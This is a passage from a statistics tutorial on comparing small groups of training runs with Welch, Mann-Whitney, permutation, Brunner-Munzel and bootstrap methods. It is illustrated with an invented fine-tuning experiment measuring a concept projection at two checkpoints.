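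Suppose each group has six runs, the control runs are all exactly 1.5, and the target runs are drawn from a distribution symmetric around 1.5. The probability of superiority is ½, but all six target runs would still land on the same side of the control runs with probability 2 × (½)⁶ = 0.031, and the Mann-Whitney test would then give p = 0.0022. At A, too, the control runs vary far less than the target runs. The p-value of 0.0022 there is exact evidence against identical distributions, but it may overstate the evidence that the target runs tend to be higher.

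### Medians, means and superiority

Mann-Whitney is a test of medians only when the two distributions have the same shape and one is shifted along the scale. Textbooks and papers often call it a test of medians, including Colas and colleagues and *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* notes that when the distributions differ by more than a shift, a difference in spread can produce a small p-value even if the means and medians are equal. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* collects further counterexamples, both real and constructed.

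In a simple example from Karch, 40% of control patients don't improve and 60% improve slightly, while 60% of treated patients improve slightly and 40% lose all their symptoms. The median is "slight improvement" in both groups, but a random treated patient does better than a random control patient 64% of the time, equally well 36% of the time and never worse. Counting ties as half, the probability of superiority is 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82.

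Larger samples don't make the Mann-Whitney test behave like a test of medians. Karch simulated one population spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another with half its values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and the other half between 0.5 and 1.5. Both medians are 0.5, but the probability that a value from the second population is higher than one from the first is 0.56. As the samples grew, the rate at which the test reported a difference rose towards 100%. These reports were false positives for someone comparing medians, but correct for someone interested in the probability of superiority.

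The group with the higher mean can also have the lower probability of superiority. Suppose the control data always produced a projection of 1.5, while the target data produced 1.4 with four seeds out of five and 2.4 with the fifth. The target mean would be 1.6, so the target data would strengthen the concept on average, but the target run would have the lower projection in 80% of pairs. With enough runs, a researcher could correctly conclude from Welch's test that the target data raise the mean projection, and from the Mann-Whitney test that target runs tend to have lower projections. She needs the mean if she plans to train many models and cares about their total projection, but the probability of superiority if she will train one model and wants to know which data will probably give the higher projection.

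With three or more recipes, a ranking by pairwise superiority may be inconsistent. Oku (2026), in *Revisiting the Brunner-Munzel test from the viewpoint of local linear approximation*, gives the groups x = (1, 6, 8), y = (2, 4, 9) and z = (3, 5, 7). A value from y exceeds one from x in five of nine pairs, and the same is true of z over y and of x over z, so no group is the best. A ranking by means is always consistent because means can't form such a loop.

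### The smallest possible p-value

Without ties, the smallest possible two-sided p-value for two equal groups is 2 divided by the number of divisions, and it occurs when the groups separate completely. Chen and colleagues' 1/35 for two groups of four fine-tuned models came from the same calculation. The last column below shows how often the groups would separate completely in the extreme case described above, where the control runs never vary and the probability of superiority is ½.

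| Runs per group | Possible divisions | Smallest exact p | Chance of separation in the extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 0.03 |

With three seeds per condition, which many papers use, an exact Mann-Whitney test can never be significant at 0.05, however far apart the groups are. *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* states that p exceeds 0.05 whenever the total sample is seven or fewer. The smallest p possible within that limit is 2/35 = 0.057, from three runs against four. A non-significant result from such a design gives no evidence about the training data, because no other result was possible.

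Welch's test has no such minimum and can return p = 0.001 from three runs per group, because it assumes the data are normally distributed. A p-value that small depends on the far tails of the distribution, and three runs provide almost no information about them.

### Ties and the normal approximation

For larger groups, software usually replaces the exact count with a normal distribution. If the two populations are identical, U has mean n₁n₂/2 and, without ties, variance n₁n₂(N + 1)/12, where N = n₁ + n₂. Here that is a mean of 18 and a variance of 39. Ties reduce the variance to

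(n₁n₂/12) × [N + 1 − Σ(t³ − t)/(N(N − 1))],

where t is the number of runs that share a value and the sum is over all the shared values. At B, two runs have a projection of 1.1, three have 1.3 and two have 1.5, so the variance is 38.2. Because U moves in steps, the approximation also subtracts ½ from its distance to the mean. This leaves (3 − 0.5)/√38.2 = 0.40 standard deviations and p = 0.69, very close to the exact 0.68.

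The approximation is less accurate in the tails. At A, it gives p = 0.005, more than twice the exact value of 0.0022. Some programs switch to it whenever the data contain a tie, and two control runs at A share the value 1.5. This tie doesn't affect the exact p-value, because both runs are in the same group and below every target run. *Assumptions and testing* (2015) discusses a comparison of eleven statistics packages that sometimes gave different Mann-Whitney results, mainly because they handled ties differently. Anyone reporting a Mann-Whitney test on a few runs should therefore say whether the p-value is exact.

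The ties in the invented data come from rounding to one decimal place. The researcher should rank the unrounded projections, which would break most of the ties and might change U at B. Other ties are real. *Assumptions and testing* discusses an example in which 19 of the 24 values were identical, and describes a rank test as unattractive for such data. A fine-tuning experiment would have the same problem if most runs in both conditions produced no misaligned answers.

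### Permuting the means

The researcher can also use a permutation test, which tests the difference in means without assuming normality. She divides the twelve projections into two groups of six in every possible way, calculates the difference in means each time, and counts how many differences are at least as large as the one she observed, in either direction. Colas and colleagues describe a version with about a thousand random divisions, but with six runs per group a computer can go through all 924.

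At A, the observed division puts the six highest values in the target group, so no other division gives a larger difference. The p-value is again 2/924 = 0.0022. At B, 556 of the 924 divisions give a difference of at least 0.1 in either direction, so p = 0.60. Welch's test gives 0.52 at B. The permutation test has the same smallest possible p-values as Mann-Whitney, but when the groups overlap it uses the distances between values as well as their order.

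The permutation test on the difference in means also requires exchangeability for its p-value to be exact. It compares means but assumes identical distributions, so unequal spreads can make its p-value misleading too. One remedy is studentising, which means dividing the test statistic by an estimate of its standard error in every relabelling. Karch explains that this makes a permutation test valid in large samples even when the distributions differ. For the difference in means, it amounts to permuting Welch's t. When the groups are equal in size, though, studentising doesn't change the p-value. The total sum of squares is the same in every relabelling, so a larger difference between the means always leaves less variation within the groups. Ranking the relabellings by t therefore gives the same order as ranking them by the difference.

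### The Brunner-Munzel test

The Brunner-Munzel test modifies Mann-Whitney in roughly the way Welch's test modifies Student's. It estimates the same probability of superiority, θ = U/(n₁n₂), but its standard error doesn't assume identical distributions. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (Nowak, Pauly and Brunner, 2022) points out that the variance in the Mann-Whitney test is correct only for identical distributions, so researchers can't use it to build a confidence interval for θ.

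The calculation starts from the scores of individual runs. Each target run has a score for how many control runs it beats, and each control run has a score for how many target runs beat it, with ties again counted as half. If these scores have sample variances a² and b², the squared standard error of θ is

a²/(n₁n₂²) + b²/(n₁²n₂).

Oku explains the formula as an approximation in which each run shifts the estimate by a separate amount and these shifts add up. The test statistic is (θ − ½) divided by the standard error, and its degrees of freedom come from a formula like Welch's.

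At B, the target runs' scores (in the table above) range from 0 to 6, with a variance of 7.6. The control runs' scores vary much less, from 2.5 to 4.5, with a variance of 0.5. The standard error of θ is 0.194, so the statistic is 0.083/0.194 = 0.43. With 5.7 degrees of freedom, p is 0.68. The simplest 95% interval for θ is 0.10 to 1.06, but θ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Oku gives an alternative that calculates the interval for the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), and converts the limits back to 0.23 and 0.87. With six runs per group, the results are therefore compatible with the target run losing three quarters of the pairs or winning most of them.

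The ordinary version fails at A because every target run beats all six control runs, so the scores don't vary and the standard error is zero. Nowak and colleagues exclude complete separation from their large-sample theory as a degenerate case. Oku mentions a workaround that replaces the zeros with small positive values, which would give a statistic of 12.7 and a p-value of about two in ten million. That p-value is far too small, because identical distributions would produce complete separation about once in 462 experiments.

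Karch and Oku recommend a permutation version of the Brunner-Munzel test when either group has fewer than ten runs. It calculates the Brunner-Munzel statistic for every relabelling of the runs and finds where the observed value falls among them. Oku advises against a newer alternative, the C² test, with fewer than fifteen observations per group. With the workaround for zero variances, the permutation version gives p = 0.0022 at A, the same as Mann-Whitney. Studentising can change how the test ranks the other relabellings, but complete separation remains the most extreme result. If the control runs never varied, all six target runs would still fall on the same side of the controls 3% of the time, and the permutation version would also report 0.0022 each time.

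## Which test keeps its false-positive rate when groups are small?

At checkpoint A, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.004 and the Mann-Whitney test gives 0.002, but six runs per group are too few to confirm either test's assumptions. Those assumptions rarely hold exactly, so the researcher needs to know how much violating them distorts the results. To simulate this, she picks two populations that don't differ in the quantity under test, draws a few values from each, runs the test at α = 0.05, and repeats the process thousands of times. The share of significant results is the false-positive rate, which should be 5%.

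### Six tests on simulated and real runs

Colas and colleagues did this in 2019 for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error from rewards. They compared six tests. Four were Student's test, Welch's test, the Mann-Whitney test, and a permutation test on the means. The fifth was a bootstrap test, which rejects when a 95% percentile bootstrap interval excludes zero. The sixth was a "ranked t-test", which ranks all the values together and applies Student's test to the ranks.

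"A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms" compares tests on groups of 2 to 100 drawn from three kinds of population: normal, bimodal (an equal mix of two normal distributions) and log-normal, which has a long tail of high values. The standard deviations were either equal or differed by a factor of two. The paper also uses small groups drawn from 192 training runs each of two algorithms, SAC and TD3, on a simulated running robot. To make the null hypothesis true, it gives the two populations the same mean, or the same median for the two rank-based tests.

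Welch's test was the most robust, with a false-positive rate slightly below Student's throughout. But it still rejected too often with skewed data, at a rate of about 0.07 for two log-normal populations with unequal spreads, and about 0.1 for a normal population against a wider log-normal one, even in large groups. The bootstrap test rejected far too often with fewer than about 40 runs per group, even when the data were normal. The Mann-Whitney rate stayed above 0.1 for two bimodal populations with unequal spreads. It was much higher when only one population was log-normal, and increased with group size. On the SAC and TD3 runs, whose standard deviations differed by only 15%, Colas and colleagues noted just a small increase in the rate for the ranked t-test. This result is reassuring, but it comes from one task and from performance scores, which may be distributed differently from measurements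 of a model's internals.

In 2019 they advised using Welch's test, and setting α at 0.01 when in doubt about normality so that the real false-positive rate stays below 0.05. They said never to use the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs per group or the permutation test with fewer than 10, and to use Mann-Whitney only after checking its assumptions carefully. Course slides titled *Reliable evaluation in reinforcement learning* also recommend Welch's test, with at least 15 seeds where possible. The result at A would be significant even at α = 0.01. However, the evidence against the Mann-Whitney and permutation tests is weaker than it looks.

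### Equal medians and the Mann-Whitney test

Colas and colleagues counted every significant Mann-Whitney result as a false positive when the medians were equal. But the test responds to the probability of superiority, which can differ from ½ even when the medians are equal. For example, a log-normal variable (the exponential of a standard normal variable), shifted and scaled to have a median of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, exceeds a standard normal value about 56% of the time, so a test of superiority should detect the difference.

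The apparent error rate increased with group size, as it did in Karch's simulation of equal medians, because larger groups make the same departure from ½ easier to detect. Colas and colleagues instead attribute the increase to the larger number of values from the long tail, but the tail's expected share of the sample doesn't change. Giving the two populations equal means wouldn't make the null hypothesis true either, because the log-normal value would then be higher only about 46% of the time.

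The bimodal result is a real error, because the probability of superiority is exactly ½ when both populations are symmetric around the same centre, whatever their spreads. Suppose the control runs cluster tightly around −1 and +1, and the target runs around −2 and +2, with n runs per group. Each target run near +2 exceeds every control run, and each one near −2 exceeds none. The estimated probability of superiority is therefore the share of target runs near +2, which has variance 1/(4n). The Mann-Whitney formula assumes identical distributions and gives about 1/(6n). The true standard error is √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times the assumed one, so in large groups a test at 5% would reject about 11% of the time. Colas and colleagues found a similar rate.

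A simulation with equal medians therefore overstates the false-positive risk for someone claiming superiority, but unequal spreads like those at A are still a problem.

### Permutation rejections that should be impossible

An exact permutation test can't reject at 0.05 with two or three runs per group, yet the tables in Colas and colleagues show that it often does. The last column below gives the rejection rates they report for two normal populations. The column before it gives the chance that every run from the population with the higher mean exceeds every run from the other.

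| Runs per group | True difference, in standard deviations | Chance of complete separation in the right direction | Rejection rate of the permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.299 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.463 | 0.461 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.260 | 0.251 |

The columns nearly match, which suggests that the program rejected whenever the groups separated completely and that the tables count only rejections in the right direction. The program would reject in those cases if it counted only relabellings with a larger difference than the observed one and ignored ties. After complete separation no relabelling gives a larger difference, so p would be zero. The test as described wouldn't produce these rejections, because it requires more than 95% of the relabelled differences to fall below the observed one, and with two runs per group only four in six can. Colas and colleagues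 published their code and the learning curves of all the SAC and TD3 runs, so anyone can check how the program handles ties.

If the training data make no difference, ignoring ties would produce significant results in a third of experiments with two runs per group and a tenth of those with three. The false-positive rate would be about 5.6% with four or five runs and practically 5% with ten. This fits the inflated rates that Colas and colleagues found in groups smaller than five, so their rule against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs probably comes from a counting error. Small groups alone can't inflate the false-positive rate of an exact permutation test, though unequal spreads still can.

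The count has to include the observed division because, under the null hypothesis, it is one of the equally likely divisions. Leaving out the observed division and its mirror image at A would give p = 0 instead of 2/924, wrongly implying that the null hypothesis could never produce such data.

The permutation function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, goes through every distinct division once if the user requests at least that many relabellings. In larger experiments, a program draws m relabellings at random and finds b with a difference at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is then

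p = (b + 1)/(m + 1),

where the added ones stand for the observed labelling. Code in the tutorial *Resampling methods* uses this formula. With 1,000 relabellings and no ties, leaving out the ones would raise the false-positive rate only from 5.0% to 5.1%. Ties do far more damage in tiny groups, because with two runs per group about a third of random relabellings reproduce the size of the observed difference. The program also needs a small tolerance when it compares differences, since rounding can make two equal means differ in the last decimal place.

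### Two to five runs per group

William Gosset, who published as "Student", developed the t-test for small samples. He checked it on measurements of 3,000 criminals, randomly divided into 750 groups of four. In *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, De Winter (2013) simulated 100,000 experiments per setting, with groups of two to five. The table shows the false-positive rates at a nominal 5%. Where the variances differ, one is 16 times the other.

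| Group sizes | Populations | Student | Welch | Ranked t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Normal, equal variances | 4.9% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 3 and 3 | Normal, equal variances | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.9% |
| 5 and 5 | Normal, equal variances | 4.9% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| 3 and 3 | Normal, unequal variances | 8.3% | 5.5% | 15.7% |
| 2 and 5 | Normal, larger variance in the group of 5 | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.6% |
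| 2 and 5 | Normal, larger variance in the group of 2 | 27.1% | 10.4% | 30.9% |
| 3 and 3 | Both log-normal | 3.4% | 2.0% | 9.9% |

De Winter concludes that a t-test is acceptable even with two observations per group, provided the expected effect is very large, and generally prefers Student's version because Welch's misses more real effects. This is reasonable if the groups are equal in size and have similar spreads. But a researcher with five runs or fewer can't tell whether the spreads are similar, and if the smaller group varies more, Student's test rejects a true null hypothesis more than a quarter of the time. Welch's test still does so 10.4% of the time, because most of the uncertainty comes from a group whose variance is estimated from two runs. Using groups of equal size prevents the worst of these errors.

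Welch's test is conservative in the smallest groups because of its degrees of freedom. *Why Welch's test is Type I error robust* (Derrick, Toher and White, 2016) describes how these vary between samples. They fall when the sample variances look unequal, which raises the threshold for significance. For two groups of two with equal population variances, de Winter calculates that Welch's test has 1.41 degrees of freedom on average, while Student's test always has 2.

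The ranked t-test gives too many false positives for another reason: it applies a t-distribution to only six ranks when there are three runs per group. Complete separation then gives p = 0.021, though the exact value is 0.10. When the populations are identical, complete separation happens in a tenth of experiments, which explains the false-positive rate of 9.9%. An exact Mann-Whitney test avoids this problem. De Winter also tried a permutation test and found error rates similar to the ranked t-test's. An exact two-sided permutation test would never have rejected with three runs per group, so that result is not evidence against exact permutation tests.

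Neither t-test rejects too often in the log-normal row because both of de Winter's populations have the same skew, which largely cancels in the difference between the means. This result therefore need not contradict Colas and colleagues. A one-sample t-test compares one group with a fixed value, so it has no second group to cancel the skew. De Winter found that its false-positive rate was 15.3% with three log-normal observations and still 13.9% with fifteen. The researcher would use this test if she ablated φ in the six target runs and tested whether the before-and-after differences averaged zero. If a few runs responded far more strongly than the rest, the test could reject too often.

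Welch's test behaves much like a one-sample test when one group contributes nearly all the variance. In the comparison where Colas and colleagues found a false-positive rate of about 0.1, the log-normal population had twice the standard deviation of the normal one, so it contributed 80% of the variance of the difference. At A, the target runs contribute 93% of the estimated variance. If the target data occasionally produce a model with an extreme projection, the real false-positive rate there could be well above 5%. Six target runs are too few to rule this out, though a p-value of 0.004 is more likely than one of 0.04 to stay below 0.05 after correcting for such an error.

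### Choosing the test after checking the data

Many researchers try to avoid these problems by testing the assumptions first. O'Reilly and den Ouden's university tutorial *Models of Learning* (2015) tells students to use a t-test, or a Mann-Whitney test if the data aren't normal, and says they should usually test for normality first.

Such a pretest has little chance of finding a problem in a small group. If the target data double the standard deviation, and so quadruple the variance, the usual F-test for equal variances misses the difference about 73% of the time with six runs per group of normal data. In de Winter's worst case, with a 16-fold difference in variance and groups of five and two, it would miss the difference in more than half of experiments. If a researcher then switched to Student's test, its false-positive rate could be very high.

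In the invented data, the variances differ by a factor of 12.8 at A and 5.6 at B. The F-test's cut-off is 7.1, so only the difference at A is significant. A researcher who followed the pretest would use Welch's test at A and Student's at B, though she has no good reason to treat the two checkpoints differently.

Normality tests have the same weakness. *Comparing two unpaired means* includes a worked example with groups of eight and nine, where the software displays a warning that one of its normality checks may be inaccurate below 20 observations. A sample that passes can also be worse for the t-test than one that fails. If a condition occasionally produces a model with an extremely strong projection, samples without such a model usually pass, although their means and variances are too low.

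When a check of the data determines which test is used, the false-positive rate of the whole procedure differs from that of either test alone. It depends on how often each test is chosen and how that test performs in the samples that lead to it. Switching from Welch's test to Mann-Whitney also changes the claim from one about means to one about how often values in one group exceed values in the other, so the research question ends up depending on the data. It's better to choose the quantity and the test before training, and to use Welch's test for means without checking the variances first, since it loses little power when they are equal.

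### Running several tests on the same runs

O'Reilly and den Ouden save time by running both tests and seeing whether they agree, instead of checking for normality first. This is harmless if the researcher has decided in advance which result counts. If she reports whichever test is significant, she gets a false positive whenever either test produces one.

With six runs per group and identical populations, an exact Mann-Whitney test at the 0.05 level rejects in 38 of the 924 ways to divide the twelve runs into two equal groups, or 4.1%. A permutation test on the means rejects in 46, or 5.0%. Running both tests and reporting whichever one rejects gives a false-positive rate between 5.0%, the higher of the two rates, and 9.1%, their sum. The rate will be well below 9.1% because the tests use the same runs and often reject together. With three runs per group, trying both Student's test and the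 ranked t-test gives a false-positive rate of at least 9.9%.

A researcher who wants to use several tests can run all of them on every relabelling of the runs and record the smallest p-value each time. The share of relabellings whose smallest p-value is at or below the smallest one from the actual labels is a valid p-value for the whole set, provided the populations are identical under the null hypothesis. Dividing α by the number of tests also works, but it is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap heavily.

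Agreement between the tests at A shows that the finding doesn't depend entirely on the distances between projections, since Mann-Whitney gives a small p-value from their order alone. Authors sometimes call a result robust when the tests agree, but agreement isn't equivalent to a second experiment, because both tests use the same twelve numbers. If six seeds happened to produce unusually strong projections, both results will reflect that. Any error in the unit of analysis or in the direction φ also affects both, and the unequal spreads at A are a reason for caution about both.

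In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two reinforcement learning algorithms with five seeds each. They report that the algorithms perform the same, but both Welch's test (p = 0.031) and a 95% bootstrap interval for the difference (259 to 1,564) showed a significant difference. They also cite an earlier experiment by Henderson and colleagues, who ran one algorithm ten times and split the runs into two sets of five. The average learning curves of the two sets could look as if they came from different algorithms.

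Disagreement between the tests is just as easy to misread. With three runs per group, Welch's test can be significant while the exact Mann-Whitney test can't be, so a mismatch may only reflect the small number of ways to divide six runs into two groups. In larger groups, one group may have the higher mean while the other has the higher probability of superiority. The researcher should then check whether one or two extreme runs account for the disagreement, and keep the test she chose beforehand as the main result.

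## Can a bootstrap confidence interval be trusted with few runs?

Papers often add a confidence interval because a p-value doesn't show how large an effect is. In machine learning, the interval frequently comes from a bootstrap, which needs no formula for the standard error and doesn't assume normal data. But when each group has only a few runs, the most common version of the bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow. At checkpoint A, it puts the effect of the target data between about 0.62 and 1.38, while Welch's interval is 0.47 to 1.53.

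### The percentile bootstrap step by step

To see directly how much her estimate varies, the researcher would have to repeat the experiment many times with new seeds. She can't afford that, so she treats the runs she has as if they were the whole population and draws new samples from them. At A, she would proceed as follows:

1. Draw six values from the target runs with replacement, so that some runs may appear several times and others not at all. One such draw is 3.1, 2.6, 3.1, 2.4, 3.0 and 2.6, with a mean of 2.8.
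2. Draw six values from the control runs in the same way, for example 1.5, 1.3, 1.7, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.5.
3. Subtract the means, which gives 1.3 here.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the differences, and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% percentile interval.

The resampled differences centre on the observed difference, 1.0, which may not be the true one. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, stresses that the bootstrap estimates a result's accuracy but can't improve it.

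Drawing 10,000 or a million resamples reduces the random noise in the interval's two limits, but the interval still comes from twelve models. Ignoring order, n distinct values give (2n − 1)!/(n!(n − 1)!) different resamples, which is only 462 for the six target runs. Every resampled difference at A lies between 0.1 (the lowest target run minus the highest control run) and 1.8 (the highest target run minus the lowest control run).

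### Why the interval is too narrow

The bootstrap underestimates the variance of a mean. It treats the six runs as a complete population, so it divides the sum of their squared deviations by n instead of n − 1, as the usual sample variance does. For the target runs, that gives 1.28/6 = 0.213 instead of 1.28/5 = 0.256. This makes the variance of a resampled mean too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n, and the standard error of the difference at A is 0.196 instead of 0.214. The bias depends on the size of each group, not the total. Hesterberg taught a course for a British government department that wanted to bootstrap a survey with only two people in each stratum. The standard error would have been too small by a factor of √½, or about 29%, however many strata there were.

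The percentile interval also does not account for uncertainty in the standard error. When the resampled differences are roughly normal, it extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, while Welch's interval extends 2.47 to allow for that uncertainty. Together, the smaller standard error and the smaller multiplier reduce the half-width at A from 2.47 × 0.214 = 0.53 to 1.96 × 0.196 = 0.38. If both populations were normal, an interval this short would contain the true difference about 87% of the time instead of 95%.

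Hesterberg calculated both effects for the mean of a single normal sample:

| Observations | Bootstrap standard error ÷ usual one | 1.96 ÷ t quantile | Resulting coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.894 | 0.706 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.949 | 0.866 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.936 | 93% |
| 40 | 0.987 | 0.969 | 94% |

Hesterberg calls it backward to use the bootstrap for small samples and the classical formulas for large ones, as many people do. Even for a strongly skewed exponential population, the ordinary t interval is more accurate than the percentile bootstrap interval up to a sample size of 34. The percentile interval's inaccuracy in small samples also explains why Colas and colleagues found that a test based on it rejects true null hypotheses far too often when groups are small.

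She can easily correct the variance of the resampled means by drawing five values instead of six from each group of six. To correct the quantiles as well, Hesterberg suggests keeping the ordinary resamples but cutting off less at each end. With six observations, the limits would be the 0.24th and 99.76th percentiles instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. This improves coverage a lot, but coverage is still poor with five observations, where the limits depend on a few rare resamples that contain the same extreme value several times.

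### What bootstrap-t and BCa correct

The bootstrap-t method resamples Welch's statistic instead of the difference itself. For each resample, the researcher calculates the difference d\* and its standard error SE\*, and then

t\* = (d\* − d)/SE\*,

where d is the observed difference. The resample above happened to miss the two lowest target runs, 1.8 and 2.1. This made its mean too high and its standard error too low, at 0.141, so t\* is 0.3/0.141 = 2.1. Divided by the original standard error, the same error of 0.3 would be only 1.4. Resamples like this show how far off an estimate can be, measured in its own standard errors, when a sample has missed part of the population. If q is the quantile of t\* at the stated level, the interval runs from

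d − q(97.5%) × SE to d − q(2.5%) × SE.

The bootstrap-t interval corrects both causes of narrowness, because SE has the right divisor and the quantiles of t\* reflect the uncertainty in the standard error. It also adjusts for skewness. In Hesterberg's simulations, it did very well on normal data even in very small samples. On exponential data it was the best of the seven intervals he compared, but it still needed about 100 observations to bring the error rate on each side within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. The percentile interval needed about 2,400 and the ordinary t interval about 4,800, so none of these intervals is reliable with six runs when the outcome is that skewed.

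*Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) cites simulations in which bootstrap-t had good coverage for a mean with 3 to 20 observations. This coverage can require very wide intervals. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) explains that a resample that misses the extreme values has a small standard deviation, which produces a large t\* and a wide interval. In the plain version of the method, with three observations in a single group, one resample in nine contains the same value three times, so SE\* is zero and t\* is infinite. This happens often enough to make both limits of a 95% interval infinite. Both limits are also infinite in a comparison of two runs with two, where a quarter of the resamples have no variation in either group.

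The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses the same resampled differences as the percentile interval but cuts them off at different points. It calculates a bias term z₀ from the share of resampled differences below the observed one. The acceleration a describes how quickly the standard error changes with the true value, and comes from the skewness of the data. The lower limit is then the quantile at level

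Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96)/(1 − a(z₀ − 1.96))),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For the upper limit, +1.96 replaces −1.96. If z₀ and a are both zero, the levels are 2.5% and 97.5% again, and BCa is identical to the percentile interval.

BCa therefore doesn't make the interval reliable with five runs. It corrects for bias and skewness, but, as Hesterberg points out, it doesn't correct the variance, which is too small, or allow for uncertainty in the standard error. At A, the acceleration is only about −0.007, so the half-width stays at 0.38. Five values also give very little information about skewness, so when BCa does make a larger correction, much of it may be noise.

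Simulations support this. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* reports that BCa intervals are narrower than bootstrap-t intervals but very often have coverage far below the nominal level. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) compared intervals for the mean of each of nine image segmentation measures. With ten observations, the ordinary t interval covered the true value significantly more often than the percentile, BCa and "basic" bootstrap intervals on every measure. With 25 or 50 observations, its advantage over BCa was significant only on some measures, and with more than 50 it disappeared. The basic interval is the mirror image of the percentile interval, and Hesterberg advises against using it at all.

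### Resampling prompts, runs or both

The researcher could also keep the trained models fixed and resample only her prompts. Knopov and Shvai tested this item-only bootstrap in simulated comparisons of two training methods with the same true average. They scored all runs on one shared test set of 4,000 items and calculated 95% intervals for the difference, with 1,000 repetitions per setting. In the main setting, two runs' scores on the same item correlated at 0.8.

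When the variance between seeds dominated, the item-only interval contained the true difference only about 53% of the time, whether each method had two runs or twelve. More runs make the estimate more accurate, but they also average out the item noise, so the interval shrinks along with the error and coverage does not improve.

A two-level bootstrap resamples both runs and items. In each round, Knopov and Shvai drew runs with replacement within each method, then drew one new set of items and applied it to all the selected runs. With the same large seed variance, this interval covered the true difference 83.5% of the time with two runs per method, and 94% to 95% of the time with five to eight.

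Those last figures depend on how much the runs agree about individual items. When Knopov and Shvai raised the correlation from 0.8 to 0.95, coverage fell to 72.5% with two runs and was still only 89.7% with five. When they lowered it to 0.5, coverage with two runs rose to 91.2%. If runs agree on nearly every item, most of the item noise cancels out of the difference between methods, so resampling the items adds hardly any width to the interval. The interval is then nearly as narrow as one from a bootstrap over a few runs alone, described above. For two normal groups of five with equal variances, that narrowness alone would reduce coverage to about 88%, close to the simulated 89.7%.

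The extreme case is two runs per method with no item noise. A resample of two runs contains the lower one twice with probability ¼. The smallest possible difference uses the lower run of the first method twice and the higher run of the second method twice, so it has probability 1/16, or 6.25%. This is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the lower limit is that smallest difference. By the same reasoning, the upper limit is the largest possible difference. The interval therefore contains zero exactly when the ranges of the two methods overlap. If the methods are identical, the ranges don't overlap in two of the six ways to divide four runs between them, so an interval labelled 95% covers the true difference of zero with probability 2/3.

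Knopov and Shvai's image experiment, with two runs per method, comes close to this case. The two-level bootstrap gave a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.016. The differences between a run of one method and a run of the other ranged from −0.0044 to 0.0157, so the 3,000 resamples added almost no information beyond the four runs themselves. Welch's interval, from −0.032 to 0.043, was more than three times as wide, even though its nominal coverage was only 90%.

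A two-level bootstrap interval can also be too wide. Part of a score is specific to one run on one item, such as a prompt that only one of the models gets wrong. Resampling runs, resampling items, and combining the two each add the variance of this part, so for a simple average it is counted about three times instead of once. When this noise dominated and the seed mattered little, Knopov and Shvai found that the intervals covered the true value 98% to 100% of the time. Intervals this wide can fail to detect a real difference.

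An interval can therefore have coverage near 95% because it includes too little seed variance and too much item variance, and the two errors roughly cancel. In a real experiment, nobody knows in advance how they will balance. The simulations also gave both methods equal spreads, so they don't cover unequal spreads like those at A. They used only one way of generating scores and one size of test set. Knopov and Shvai recommend the Welch interval on run scores for three or fewer runs per method, and reserve the bootstrap for composite statistics with more runs.

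### Where the bootstrap is useful

The researcher doesn't need a bootstrap for a plain difference in means, because she can use Welch's formula. A bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as a single score that combines several measurements for a whole condition, or the effect of ablating a direction divided by the effect of ablating the entire layer. She can recalculate the quantity in every resample and use the spread of the results as an estimate of its standard error. With few runs, she should still widen the interval by drawing one value fewer from each group and using a t quantile in place of 1.96. For the difference at A, this gives a half-width of 0.53, the same as Welch's.

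If the composite is a single number per run, such as an average over several benchmarks, she can apply Welch's test to it directly. Ratios need particular care when the denominator may be close to zero. The effect of the target data is 1.0 at A and 0.1 at B, and the bootstrap is helpful here because it shows that calling the effect "ten times as large at A" would mean very little. In roughly a quarter of resamples the effect at B is negative, which makes the ratio negative too, and in others it is so small that the ratio runs into the hundreds.

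Medians have no simple standard error formula either, so people often bootstrap them. In small samples, the resampled medians take only a few different values, and their spread depends heavily on the gaps between the middle observations. Hesterberg still finds the percentile interval for a median reasonable. With six runs, the range of the sample also gives an exact interval. The population median lies outside that range only if all six runs fall on the same side of the median, which has probability 2 × (½)⁶ = 3.1%. The range from 1.8 to 3.1 is therefore a 97% confidence interval for the median projection of target runs at A, whatever the shape of the distribution.

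The bootstrap works best with many items and a claim about fixed models. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared two compressed versions of the language model Qwen2.5-7B on the same 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracies, averaged over five samples of calibration text (the text used to tune the compression), differed by 0.58 percentage points, and a paired percentile bootstrap gave a 95% interval from −2.24 to 1.34. With so many problems, the factor (n − 1)/n is practically 1. But Singh also found that changing the calibration sample reversed the ranking of the two compression methods in five of eight such comparisons, and resampling the problems can't capture that variation.

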